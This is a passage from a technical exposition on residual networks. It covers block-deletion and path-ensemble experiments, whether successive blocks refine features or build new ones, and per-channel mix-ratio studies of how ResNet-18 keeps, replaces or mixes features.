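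Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, deleting a downsampling block had a modest effect, and deleting any other block had no noticeable effect. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results, although deleting its downsampling blocks had a larger effect.

Veit and colleagues explain the difference between VGG and ResNet by the number of paths. Deleting a layer breaks the only path through VGG, but deleting a block leaves half the paths through a ResNet intact. Another, simpler reason is that a plain network, unlike a residual stage, does not keep its channels aligned from layer to layer. After a deletion, every channel entering the next VGG layer therefore carries features that layer was not trained to process, while the next ResNet block receives its usual input minus the deleted block's contribution.

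That contribution may be small. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) measured the input and output of each block's convolutions in a 110-layer ResNet. It attributes the network's tolerance of block deletion to small outputs that barely change the feature map. This explanation does not require separate paths that act like an ensemble.

When Veit and colleagues deleted several randomly chosen blocks, the error rose smoothly, from about 6% for the intact network to around 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks gone. With 20 gone, performance dropped severely. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper gives a millionth by mistake).

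Long paths suffer most, because a path survives only if it avoids every deleted block. After d deletions, the surviving share of paths of length x is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. For 10 deletions out of 54, this gives:

| Path length | Share of paths that survive |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 17 | 1.5% |
| 27 | 0.04% |

The number of surviving paths doesn't by itself explain the rise in error. After ten deletions, more than seven billion paths of length 11 remain, yet the ResNet's error more than tripled. Veit and colleagues take the smoothness of the rise as a sign of ensemble behaviour, because an ensemble's accuracy also depends smoothly on its size. But they also note that each extra member improves an ensemble less than the one before. An ordinary ensemble with billions of members should therefore lose almost nothing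 when it shrinks.

Another experiment swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same shape, which moved some late transformations ahead of early ones. The error rose smoothly with the amount of reordering, so the blocks cannot all depend on a strict order. The result fits the view that blocks within a stage mostly refine the same features.

### Which paths carry the training signal

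During training, the gradient tells the optimizer how a small change in an early value would affect the loss. Unlike the activations, it splits exactly into one term per path. Suppose every layer holds a single number and the functions of three blocks have slopes g₁, g₂ and g₃ at the current input. The slope of the whole stack is

(1 + g₁)(1 + g₂)(1 + g₃) = 1 + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₁g₂ + g₁g₃ + g₂g₃ + g₁g₂g₃

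These are the same eight paths. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves that, in general, each path contributes the product of the matrices of slopes along it.

If each slope is 0.25, a path through one block contributes 0.25 and a path through ten contributes about one millionth. But there are many more medium-length paths than short ones. With 54 blocks, paths through about 11 blocks together contribute the most, and paths through 5 to 17 blocks account for nearly all of the total across all paths.

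Veit and colleagues concluded that almost all of the gradient in their trained 54-block network comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They ran batches of images through the whole network but sent the gradient back along one random path at a time, with 1,000 measurements for each path length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They multiplied its average size at each path length by the number of paths of that length to estimate how much those paths contribute in total.

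This calculation adds up the sizes of the gradients from different paths, but gradients also have directions, so they can cancel or reinforce one another. The product therefore isn't quite each length's share of the total gradient.

The measurements also come from a trained network, and the balance between paths can shift during training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) traces such a shift to the learned scale in batch normalization. An option in PyTorch's code initially sets the scale of each block's last normalization to zero. The blocks' convolutions then contribute nothing at first, so only one of ResNet-18's 256 paths carries a signal.

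Veit and colleagues tested whether training needs the long paths by training a new network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch. Path lengths during training centred on 11.5 blocks, and none exceeded 23. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for a network trained in full, and the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths are thus unnecessary for reaching this accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the selection changed with every batch, so all 54 blocks were still trained, and the experiment does not show that a fixed network of 23 blocks would do as well.

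A gradient also measures how the output responds to small changes, not how a unit's activation arose. A feature could reach a dog-head unit mainly through long paths even if the gradient flowed back mainly through short ones during training.

### Where the ensemble comparison breaks down

Each block in a ResNet applies a nonlinear function to the sum of all earlier outputs, so the network's paths don't compute separate answers that are then averaged, as the members of an ordinary ensemble do.

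Suppose the second block computes an AND of a fur feature from the skip connection and an ear feature that the first block added. It outputs 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. Adding its outputs for each path alone therefore gives 0 instead of 1, because the response depends on both paths together.

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that the running sum after n blocks has only n + 1 terms, and that it can be split exactly into 2ⁿ separate paths if all blocks are linear. For nonlinear blocks, they developed an approximate expansion whose remainder may not disappear as the approximation becomes more detailed.

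Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, defend the ensemble view with a formula of this kind. They multiply each block's contribution by a factor λ and expand the result in powers of λ:

y = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + …

Here z is the input of the first block, and the second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. The first sum has one term per block, as if each block received the original input directly. For each pair, the formula contains Fⱼ′(z), the slope of the later block at the original input, applied to what the earlier block added, rather than the composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)) that a picture of separate paths suggests. The later terms shrink quickly when λ is small, but they need not be small in a standard ResNet, where λ = 1. Dherin and Munn themselves call the ensemble analogy inexact because the paths share weights.

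Barzilai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analyzing networks whose number of channels grows without limit, where training becomes equivalent to a fixed mathematical procedure. In this setting, a ResNet acts like a weighted ensemble of convolutional networks of different depths. But individual weights barely change during training in this limit, so the theory can't explain how a unit learns to detect dog heads.

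The parts of a trained ResNet also perform badly on their own, evidently because its blocks have learned to work together. In *Stimulative Training of Residual Networks*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested smaller networks contained in larger ones on CIFAR-10. A 32-layer network inside a 56-layer ResNet reached 46.80% accuracy, compared with 92.63% for a 32-layer ResNet trained separately. A 20-layer network reached 55.28% inside a 32-layer ResNet but only 23.17% inside a 56-layer one.

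How well parts of a network work alone depends on the training procedure as well as on the skip connections. Ye and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 while pushing randomly chosen sub-networks to match the full network's output. One sub-network's accuracy rose from 60% to 79%, and the full network's rose from 77.3% to 81.07%.

Some evidence for the ensemble view comes from shallow networks with many branches. In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) used ten parallel sets of convolutions in each block and added all their outputs to the skip connection. Their 14-layer network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, close to the published 6.61% and 6.37% of 110-layer ResNets with as many parameters. In their own runs, though, the 110-layer ResNet reached 6.02%. An 8-layer network with 23 branches per block had an error of 7.37%, so some depth was still necessary. Many parallel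 branches can therefore largely replace depth on this task, but this could be true even if the branches did not act as an ensemble.

The number of paths also depends on how one describes the network. Meng and colleagues' conversion replaces skip connections with extra channels without changing the network's outputs. In the converted network, all paths between a given pair of neurons pass through the same number of layers.

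### Deletion in other networks, and in single units

The CIFAR-10 network in the deletion experiments had 54 pre-activation blocks, while ResNet-18 has 8 blocks, with a ReLU after every addition. Deleting one block from ResNet-18 therefore removes a larger share of the computation. It can also change which values the following ReLU sets to zero, which affects both In and Pre in the next block.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested the role of depth by resetting one block at a time to its random initial weights. On ImageNet, averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage, the error of a 152-layer ResNet rose only from 31.74% to 32.42%, and that of a 50-layer one from 34.74% to 38.54%. In smaller networks such as ResNet-18, many blocks that tolerated a reset on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to it on ImageNet. The networks were pre-activation ResNets,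 without batch normalization in the main experiments, so the figures don't apply directly to the standard ResNet-18.

Blocks that are dispensable one at a time may still matter together, so their joint effect has to be measured separately. When Zhang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks without any of these blocks, the error was 41.50%.

A more recent comparison also casts doubt on how general the tolerance is. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) removed random sets of blocks from several image networks and omitted ResNet from the results because it was "much more fragile" than ViT-B, a vision transformer. ViT-B's accuracy fell to almost zero when a third of its blocks were removed.

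*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block with other disturbances of the same size at the same place in the residual stream. MambaVision is an image network that differs in design from ResNets but also has residual blocks. Most of the damage from removing a single block reflected how sensitive the stream was to disturbance at that point, and little was specific to what the block had computed. If the same is true of ResNets, a large rise in error after deleting a block does not by itself show that the block supplies an important feature.

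These accuracy figures don't measure whether a particular concept detector survives. The last layer of ResNet-18 computes each class score by adding weighted activations from 512 channels. Suppose a dog-head channel has an average activation of 5 and a weight of 0.2 for the correct class, so it contributes 1 to the score. If that class leads the next one by 3, deleting a block could silence the channel and the network would still give the right answer, provided the other channels changed little. A dog-head unit could also keep responding to dog heads while damage to other channels changes the predicted class.

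## Whether successive blocks refine features or build new ones

Some ResNets keep working when a block is removed or two blocks are swapped, which is surprising if every block builds on features that only the previous block supplies. On a hierarchical account of what blocks do, each block adds a more abstract feature, so successive blocks might detect fur, then ears, then dog heads. On a refinement account, all the blocks in a stage work on the same features, and abstraction increases only when a new stage begins.

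### The case for each account

The hierarchical account fits much of what researchers see inside image networks. InceptionV1, for example, builds its car detector from window and wheel units. The convolutions and ReLU in a residual block can also combine features this way. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks but only four stages, so if most blocks only refined existing features, the network would have few steps in which to get from edges to dog breeds.

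*Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that the first block of a stage roughly estimates each feature and the later blocks refine the estimate. In this account, if the first block detects simple shapes, so does the rest of the stage. More abstract features appear at the next downsampling block.

They argue that skip connections would be a poor design for replacing features, because a block would have to learn to subtract its input, which should be at least as hard as learning to copy it. Since the residual design helps, each block's output probably stays close to its input most of the time. Refinement would also explain the deletion and shuffling results of Veit and colleagues, because a missing step leaves the next block with the same features, estimated less accurately.

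A highway layer can easily replace an old value by opening its gate. Greff and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet and a 50-layer highway network on ImageNet, with similar numbers of parameters. The top-5 error was 7.17% for the ResNet and 7.53% for the highway network. Easier replacement brought no advantage on this task, although the comparison did not measure how often either network replaces features.

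### The zero-mean condition

Let aₖ be a channel's value after block k of a stage, and let A be the value on which the feature converges for the same image. Greff and colleagues say that a feature keeps its identity if every estimate is correct on average over images:

E[aₖ − A] = 0

The same condition holds for the previous block, so E[aₖ₋₁ − A] = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other removes A:

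E[aₖ − aₖ₋₁] = 0

A residual block adds F to its input, so aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + F, and therefore

E[F] = 0

The block may raise the channel on some images and lower it on others, but its contribution must average zero.

The highway formula follows from the same condition if each layer produces a new estimate and combines it with the old one as accurately as possible. If the errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for the old estimate and 4 for the new one, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, so even a much less accurate new estimate reduces the variance slightly.

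To test the condition, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 validation images through a trained ResNet-50 and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the error aₖ − A for every block. In the first three stages, the mean error was close to zero. The standard deviation fell from block to block, as it should if the estimates converge. In stage 4, however, the blocks underestimated the final values, which Greff and colleagues call a probable weak link in the architecture. The test therefore gives the refinement account the least support in the stage that contains the late concept detectors.

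Even a mean contribution of zero is weak evidence that a channel still detects the same feature after a block. Suppose half the images show fur and half show wheels, and a channel is 1 on fur and 0 on wheels. If a block adds −1 on fur and +1 on wheels, its mean contribution is zero, but it has turned a fur detector into a wheel detector. Batch normalization also fixes the mean of Pre on the training data at the learned shift β, whatever the convolutions compute. The published errors are averages over all channels and positions, so a rise in one channel can cancel a fall in another.

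The shrinking standard deviation also doesn't show whether blocks refine features or build new ones. Nobody can observe A directly, and the obvious substitute is the output of the stage's last block. The error after any block is then the negative of what the remaining blocks add. Even if four blocks each add an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the error falls from √3 after the first block to √2, 1 and finally 0.

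The underestimation in stage 4 is still consistent with refinement. For example, a channel could output 2, 3 and 4 on dog heads after the stage's first, second and third blocks, and 0 on everything else. It would detect dog heads after every block, even though its first two values underestimate the final one. The ReLU after the addition also raises averages. If In is 0 and Pre is equally often 1 and −1, Pre has a mean of 0 but Post has a mean of 0.5.

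### Blocks as gradient steps

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement by its effect on the loss. Let h be the values entering a block and F(h) what the block adds. If F(h) is small, a Taylor expansion of the loss L gives

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

When a block adds a small change to its input h, the loss L changes by about the dot product of that change and the gradient ∂L/∂h, which is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the block adds (−0.1, 0.1), the loss changes by about −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training favours blocks whose output points the opposite way. Applied to one block after another, this approximation describes the network as a series of small steps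 that lower the loss. These steps change the activations for a single image as it passes through the network, whereas ordinary gradient descent changes the weights during training.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether residual blocks act like gradient descent steps on the features. They measured the cosine between F(h), the update a block adds to its input h, and the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The cosine is −1 for a step directly opposite the gradient and 0 for a step perpendicular to it. In four architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine was negative for all blocks, especially the later ones.

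The resemblance to a gradient step is loose. In the last block of a 110-layer ResNet, the cosine between the block's output and the loss gradient was around −0.1. The output has 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers, and a random direction in that many dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so the alignment is unlikely to be chance. But a cosine of −0.1 means that only about 1% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest has no first-order effect on the loss. A negative cosine is also compatible with the hierarchical account, since a block that turns a fur channel into a useful dog-head channel lowers the loss too.

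### Early blocks build and later blocks refine

The size of a block's output relative to its input says more about which account applies. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured this ratio in the same four architectures, and also removed blocks one at a time:

| Network | Blocks | Between stages | Change made by the first blocks | Removing the first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 3 × 18 | learned 1×1 convolutions | moderate | moderate damage |
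| Wide ResNet | 3 × 4 | learned 1×1 convolutions | moderate | moderate damage |
| Average-pooling ResNet | 3 × 10 | averaging, no weights | up to twice the size of the input | catastrophic |
| Single-representation ResNet | 10 | no separate stages | up to twice the size of the input | catastrophic |

In the last two networks, later blocks changed their input much less, and removing most of them did little harm. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the first blocks had to build new features because these networks have only one convolution outside their residual blocks. In the other two networks, the learned convolutions between stages can build some of the new features. Overall, they found that blocks tend to refine features, but early blocks build new ones when no other part of the network does.

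The last blocks mostly decide close cases. Jastrzębski and colleagues call an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would change whether it is classified correctly. In the last five blocks of ResNet-110, the next block corrected a considerable share of the borderline images, while accuracy on the whole dataset barely moved. Applying the last block 20 more times, with its output rescaled, raised accuracy on the borderline test images from 43% to 53%, a gain of roughly five images out of about 51.

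If later blocks all perform the same refinement, they should be able to share weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 in which all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage used the same convolutions, with separate batch normalization for each use. Its test error was 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a ResNet-38 with about as many parameters and 6.13% for the ordinary ResNet-110, which has three times as many. Reusing the same convolutions thus gave some of the benefit of depth. When the blocks also shared batch normalization, activations exploded at the start of training and the network did worse than the ResNet-38.

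Vision transformers seem to allow more reuse. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the layers of DINOv2, a large vision transformer, with two blocks that each run many times. Trained to reproduce the activations of every original layer, the two blocks kept 96% of DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy. In a smaller version of DINOv2, swapping layers within a phase, meaning a run of layers that one block can replace, preserved accuracy, but swapping layers between phases made the model collapse. The phases resemble the stages of a ResNet, except that they emerge in training rather than from changes in resolution.

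The results of Jastrzębski and colleagues come from small photographs with 10 or 100 classes, so they may understate how much late blocks build new features. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found that the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 already make the classes easy to separate, and that later layers change the representation much less. An ImageNet network has to distinguish 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds, so its last blocks may have to build more new features.

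### Newer measurements

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, found a very regular kind of refinement. They approximated each block by a linear map from small changes in its input to changes in its output. In trained ResNets, the directions these maps amplified most were similar from block to block, and each image's activations moved along a line in roughly equal steps. Successive blocks seemed to keep adding to the same evidence. When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections from networks with eight blocks, the directions no longer matched. However, they used small datasets and a large weight penalty, which strengthens the effect. Their convolutional networks reached at most 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

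The weights of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet give a less tidy picture. The first 1×1 convolution of a bottleneck block reads from the residual stream, and the last one writes to it. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, compared neighbouring blocks within each stage. For the reading convolution, they took the mixture of input channels to which it responds most strongly. For the writing convolution, they took the mixture of output channels that it can change most. A similarity of 1 means the same mixture:

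| Convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (input mixture) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Writing (output mixture) | – | – | – | – | 0.03 |

Random mixtures would have a similarity of 0.05 or less. Neighbouring blocks therefore read similar mixtures of channels but write to unrelated ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they keep correcting the same features. But the comparison covers only the strongest mixture of each convolution. Batch normalization also rescales every channel after the writing convolution, and Jeong and colleagues leave open whether this rescaling hides a similarity in what the blocks write.

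Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found abrupt changes between layers in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with residual blocks. For each of 10,000 images, they found the nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how it ranked by distance at another. Their score is about 0 if the nearest neighbours stay the same and about 1 if the ranking is random. The score changed smoothly with depth in vision transformers, but in ConvNeXt, measured relative to a middle layer, it rose from around 0.2 at layer 5 to around 0.3 at layer 6, then fell below 0.2 at layer 7. Simple classifiers trained on each layer also recognized some classes well at one layer and badly at the next.

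Some of that irregularity may be noise, because the classifiers' test sets contained only about five images of each class. But the same test gave smoother results for transformers, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it. ConvNeXt networks with other training objectives also changed more smoothly, which suggests that training matters as well as architecture. The choice of layers can matter too. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared ResNets of different sizes and found more similar concepts at the outputs of residual blocks than at layers inside them. Measurements that mix the two could fluctuate even if the residual stream changed gradually.

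*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each stage of ResNet-50. The features were mostly edges, colours and textures in stages 1 and 2, and more abstract in stages 3 and 4. Both accounts predict this increase in abstraction. Researchers would need to take the same measurement within stages to tell whether abstraction jumps at the stage boundaries or grows with every block.

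Whether blocks refine features or build new ones may also depend on the feature, even within the same network. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) compared a ResNet's final concepts with the activations on the skip connection and in the convolutional branch of each block. Simple features, such as colours, appeared early and then passed through the skip connections with little change. Complex features formed gradually, with contributions from both the skip connections and the convolutional branches. The comparison used whole sets of activations, so it does not show whether the two contributions combined in a single channel.

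### Following one channel through a stage

Because channels stay aligned within a stage, researchers can compare what the same channel responds to after each block. *Visualizing Residual Networks* (Chu, Yang and Tadinada, 2017) makes this comparison for ResNet-50, using the nine image patches that activated each channel most strongly. After block 2.0, channel 400 responded to spots of light. Three of its top nine patches showed light sources and six showed highlights on shiny surfaces. In later blocks of the stage, eight of the nine showed highlights, and the channel seemed to respond to the spot together with its surroundings. Each of these later blocks widens the receptive field by 16 pixels, so more of the surroundings can affect the channel.

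Chu and colleagues picked that channel because it was interesting. Four randomly chosen channels from stage 1 gave more mixed results. One barely changed, and one became more selective for complex line patterns. A third first responded to slightly curved dark lines, then to loops and tighter curves. The fourth had no recognizable pattern after the first block but responded to parallel lines after the second, which looks more like a new feature than a refinement.

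Chu and colleagues also chose four channels at random from stage 4. Men in suits appeared in seven of the nine image patches that activated one channel most strongly after block 4.0, and in all nine after block 4.2. A perfume bottle dropped out of the top nine patches for a channel that detected truss structures, and the channel came to respond more strongly to cranes and satellite dishes. A mosaic channel hardly changed, and another channel stopped responding strongly to horned animals. They describe all four as refinement, but the loss of the horned animals could equally mean that the channel had switched to another feature.

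Channel 1660, another hand-picked example from stage 4, shows how a late detector can form. Tandem bicycles appeared in one of its top nine patches after block 4.0, six after block 4.1 and all nine after block 4.2. Chu and colleagues found that the output the convolutions added to the channel responded to bicycles with two seats in block 4.1 and to spokes in block 4.2. Each block thus appears to have added evidence for part of the object to what the channel already carried. The top nine patches show only the strongest responses, however, so the channel may have responded more weakly to many other tandems from the start.

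Chu and colleagues also looked briefly at AlexNet, a 2012 network without skip connections. Its channels have no fixed counterparts in the next layer, so the researchers matched units by the images that activated them most. Few pairs shared more than one of these images, and few showed refinement as clear as in the ResNet. This suggests that skip connections encourage refinement, but AlexNet is also much shallower, so each layer may have to change the features more. In preliminary checks across ResNet-50's stage boundaries, one old feature usually had several counterparts in the new stage, which then diverged. This is consistent with new features arising mainly at those boundaries.

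### What the accounts predict for a late unit

A dog-head unit in the last block of stage 4 illustrates the difference. If the block refines an existing feature, the value arriving through the skip connection (In) already responds to dog heads, and the convolutions' output (Pre) raises that value on real heads or lowers it on lookalikes. Removing the convolutions would leave a less accurate dog-head detector. If the block builds a new feature, In carries something simpler, such as fur, or nothing relevant, and removing the convolutions would leave no dog-head detector in that channel.

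Successive blocks can both refine a feature and build a new one in the same channel if they refine it by adding context. Suppose a channel has a value of 3 for every bicycle. Two successive blocks each add 2 if they detect evidence of a second rider's seat and subtract 2 if they don't. They add nothing on images without bicycles. The channel originally responded to all bicycles, but after the two blocks it responds mainly to tandems.

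| Image | Before the two blocks | After one block | After two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem bicycle | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Ordinary bicycle | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second subtraction would give −1 for an ordinary bicycle, which the ReLU turns into 0. If half the bicycles are tandems, the convolutions' contribution averages zero in each block. Each block only makes an existing detector more selective, which fits the refinement account. But the channel starts as a bicycle detector and ends as a tandem detector, so the two blocks together build a more specific concept from an older feature and new evidence.

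Whether to call this refinement depends on how narrowly one defines the feature. A more useful measurement is how strongly In and Pre each respond to the images that activate the finished unit. Longon found that this balance varies across channels in ResNet-18. Some channels keep the old feature, some overwrite it with a new one, and others mix the two.

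## How single channels keep, replace or mix features

Two studies of ResNet-18 provide the most direct evidence on what the addition does in single channels. In the first, from 2024, Longon measured whether each channel keeps the feature that arrives by the skip connection, replaces it with a new one or mixes the two. In the second, from a 2025 computer vision workshop, Longon looked for channels that add a small and a large version of the same pattern. Both studies use PyTorch's ImageNet-trained weights, so the results come from one trained network.

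### The mix ratio

For each channel of a block, Longon optimized one image to maximize In at the channel's centre neuron and another to maximize Pre there. Call these images X_In and X_Pre. The mix ratio compares how strongly the finished channel responds to them:

M = Post(X_In) / Post(X_Pre)

A high ratio means that the old feature still drives the channel and the new one hardly does. A low ratio means the reverse, and a ratio near 1 means that both drive it about equally. Post is the sum of In and Pre after a ReLU, so a few invented activations show how each case can arise:

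| Case | In + Pre on X_In | In + Pre on X_Pre | Mix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 |
| Mixing | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 |
| Replacing | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0.2 |

A channel that requires two parts of an object (an AND gate) can have the same ratio near 1 as a channel that accepts either of two alternatives (an OR gate). Longon compares this ratio to an OR gate, because either feature alone activates the channel. Suppose each feature contributes 4 when it is present, and an offset in Pre subtracts 3. Either feature alone then gives 4 − 3 = 1, and both together give 5. Without the offset, either feature alone gives 4 and both give 8. The ratio is 1 in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would also need the channel's response to images that contain both features.

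A high ratio can also hide a change in what a channel detects. Longon capped the ratio at 5 and also gave a 5 to channels with a negative Pre, counting them as keeping their feature. But a block that only lowers a channel's activation can make the channel more selective. If In responds to dog heads and teddy bears, and Pre is negative for teddy bears, the channel becomes a more selective dog-head detector.

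Feature visualization normally shifts the image at random between optimization steps, but with large shifts the finished image did not reliably activate the centre neuron. Longon therefore used no shifts in blocks 1.1 and 2.0 and small ones in block 3.0 and part of block 2.1, which made the images somewhat harder to interpret. Block 1.0 is missing from both studies because its input comes from a max pooling layer, where the gradient is often zero and the optimization gets stuck. The remaining seven blocks have 1,856 channels.

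### Ratios from block 1.1 to block 4.1

The ratios differ sharply between kinds of block:

| Blocks | Kind | Mix ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | downsampling | mostly replacing |
| 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 | ordinary | spread over keeping, mixing and replacing |
| 4.1 | ordinary, last in the network | all 512 channels below 0.25 |

In block 1.1, for example, channel 25 keeps its old feature, channel 38 replaces its old feature with a new one, and channel 19 mixes old and new. Almost none of the ratios in block 4.1 are exactly zero, so the image optimized for In usually still activates the finished channel a little.

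In a downsampling block, the skip connection passes through a learned 1×1 convolution, so the ratio compares two newly computed values, and even a ratio of 5 would not mean that an old channel had survived unchanged. Longon leaves open why the value from the 3×3 convolutions usually dominates. One possible reason is that these convolutions can detect patterns spread over several positions, while the 1×1 convolution takes input from only one position at a time.

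The histogram bins make replacement look more concentrated than keeping. They are 0.25 wide and run from 0 to 5, so the ratio falls into the lowest bin if X_Pre activates a channel more than four times as strongly as X_In, but can fall into any of the top four if X_In is the stronger by that much. In block 4.1, X_Pre is more than four times as effective in every channel, so the binning does not account for the result there.

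### Small weights and negative values

A channel can keep its old feature because the convolutions add little to it. Longon tested this in blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. Channels with higher mix ratios had a smaller learned scale γ in the block's last batch normalization. On average, they also had smaller weights in the second convolution.

The size of γ controls how much Pre varies. With γ = 0.1, Pre hardly changes from image to image, and In passes through with little more than a constant added. The size of the convolution weights cannot have this effect by itself, because doubling all the weights into a channel would also double the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the normalization would cancel the change. The smaller convolution weights are probably a by-product of the small γ, perhaps because training shrinks weights that have little influence on the output.

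It is less clear how a block removes an old feature. Only a negative Pre can do this, and Longon found that Pre was negative on X_In in many channels. In blocks 2.1 and 3.1, it was significantly lower in channels with a ratio below 1 than in those with a ratio above 1. But it was also negative in many channels that keep their old feature.

This comparison is also partly circular, because the ratio includes Pre's response to X_In, so strong inhibition lowers a channel's ratio by definition. For example, if In is 4 on X_In and Post is 5 on X_Pre, the ratio is 4/5 = 0.8 when Pre is 0 on X_In, but 1/5 = 0.2 when Pre is −3.

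A test on photographs avoids the problem. For each channel, Longon took the ImageNet validation images on which In was positive and calculated the rank correlation between In and Pre. A correlation of −1 would mean that Pre always falls as In rises. If blocks replace features by erasing the old ones, channels with low mix ratios should have more negative correlations than channels with high ratios. They did in block 3.1, but not in blocks 1.1 or 2.1.

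Longon calls these results conflicting and suggests that replacement may depend more on large weights than on inhibition. If so, "replacing" is a slightly misleading word. If In reaches 4 and Pre reaches 40, the new feature dominates the channel, but the old one still adds 4 whenever it is present. A photograph with the old feature but not the new one could then still activate the channel.

### What a low ratio means in the last block

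The late concept detectors of ResNet-18 are in stage 4, so the low ratios in block 4.1 matter most for the question of how such detectors arise. At first sight, they suggest that the last block discards what the skip connection delivers. But at least three different processes produce the same ratio:

| Case | In + Pre on X_In | In + Pre on X_Pre | Mix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the old feature | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0.2 |
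| Outweighing it | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0.2 |
| Amplifying it | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 + 37 = 40 | 0.2 |

The last row shows a case where In already responds to dog heads. The image optimized for In might show a rough head with fur and two eyes, which also moderately activates Pre. The image optimized for Pre might add the right muzzle and ears. On that image, Pre rises to 37 and In is still 3, compared with 4 on its own image. Both terms support the same concept, even though the ratio of 0.2 suggests replacement.

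If Pre were just an amplified copy of In, the same image would be best for both, and the ratio would be 1. The ratio is low only if the block is both stronger and more selective than its input.

In's response to X_Pre would distinguish amplification from the other two cases, since it is 3 in the example above and 0 in the others. Longon does not report these responses for block 4.1, but shows the optimized images and top photographs for the block's three channels with ratios closest to 1 (154, 68 and 496). Longon sees "significant feature convergence" in these channels, meaning that In and Pre respond to much the same thing, which makes In redundant. This fits amplification better than erasure. But these are only three of 512 channels, and they may not be typical because they have the highest ratios in the block.

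Evidence from ResNet-50 also points to amplification. Chu and colleagues followed a channel for tandem bicycles through stage 4 and found that the last two blocks added evidence for bicycle parts to an existing detector. The underestimation that Greff and colleagues found in stage 4 also fits amplification, although adding new features could have the same effect.

By contrast, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that late blocks in their CIFAR-10 networks changed their input relatively little. This may not conflict with the mix-ratio result, because they averaged over ordinary images and whole layers, while the mix ratio uses images that push a single neuron to an extreme. A channel could have a Pre of 37 on its optimized image and a Pre of 1 on most photographs. The networks also differ in depth. After the first block, the last stage of ResNet-110 spreads its changes over 17 blocks, while the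 last stage of ResNet-18 has only block 4.1.

### Separating rescaling from new directions

A different way to separate old from new is to look at all channels at once. Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Residual Connections*, split a block's output f into a part parallel to the incoming stream x and a part at right angles to it:

f∥ = αx, where α = (x · f) / (x · x)

f⊥ = f − f∥

The parallel part multiplies every channel by the same factor, and the orthogonal part changes the balance between channels. If x is (3, 0) and f is (1.5, 2), then α = 4.5/9 = 0.5. The parallel part is (1.5, 0), which makes the existing feature 50% stronger. The orthogonal part is (0, 2), which activates the second channel, which was zero in x.

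Oh and colleagues then trained networks that add only the orthogonal part. For an 18-layer pre-activation ResNet, the average accuracy over five runs hardly changed:

| Dataset | Whole output added | Orthogonal part only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 95.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.67% | 77.87% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 62.04% | 62.65% |

In this version, they computed the two parts separately at each position. The result suggests that blocks do not need to rescale the whole stream, but they may still need to amplify individual features. For example, suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the block adds (3, 0), which doubles the first channel. Then α = 9/25 = 0.36, and the part orthogonal to the stream is (1.92, −1.44). This part accounts for 64% of the squared length of the block's output, even though the block only strengthened an existing feature. With hundreds of channels, the orthogonal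 share would usually be larger.

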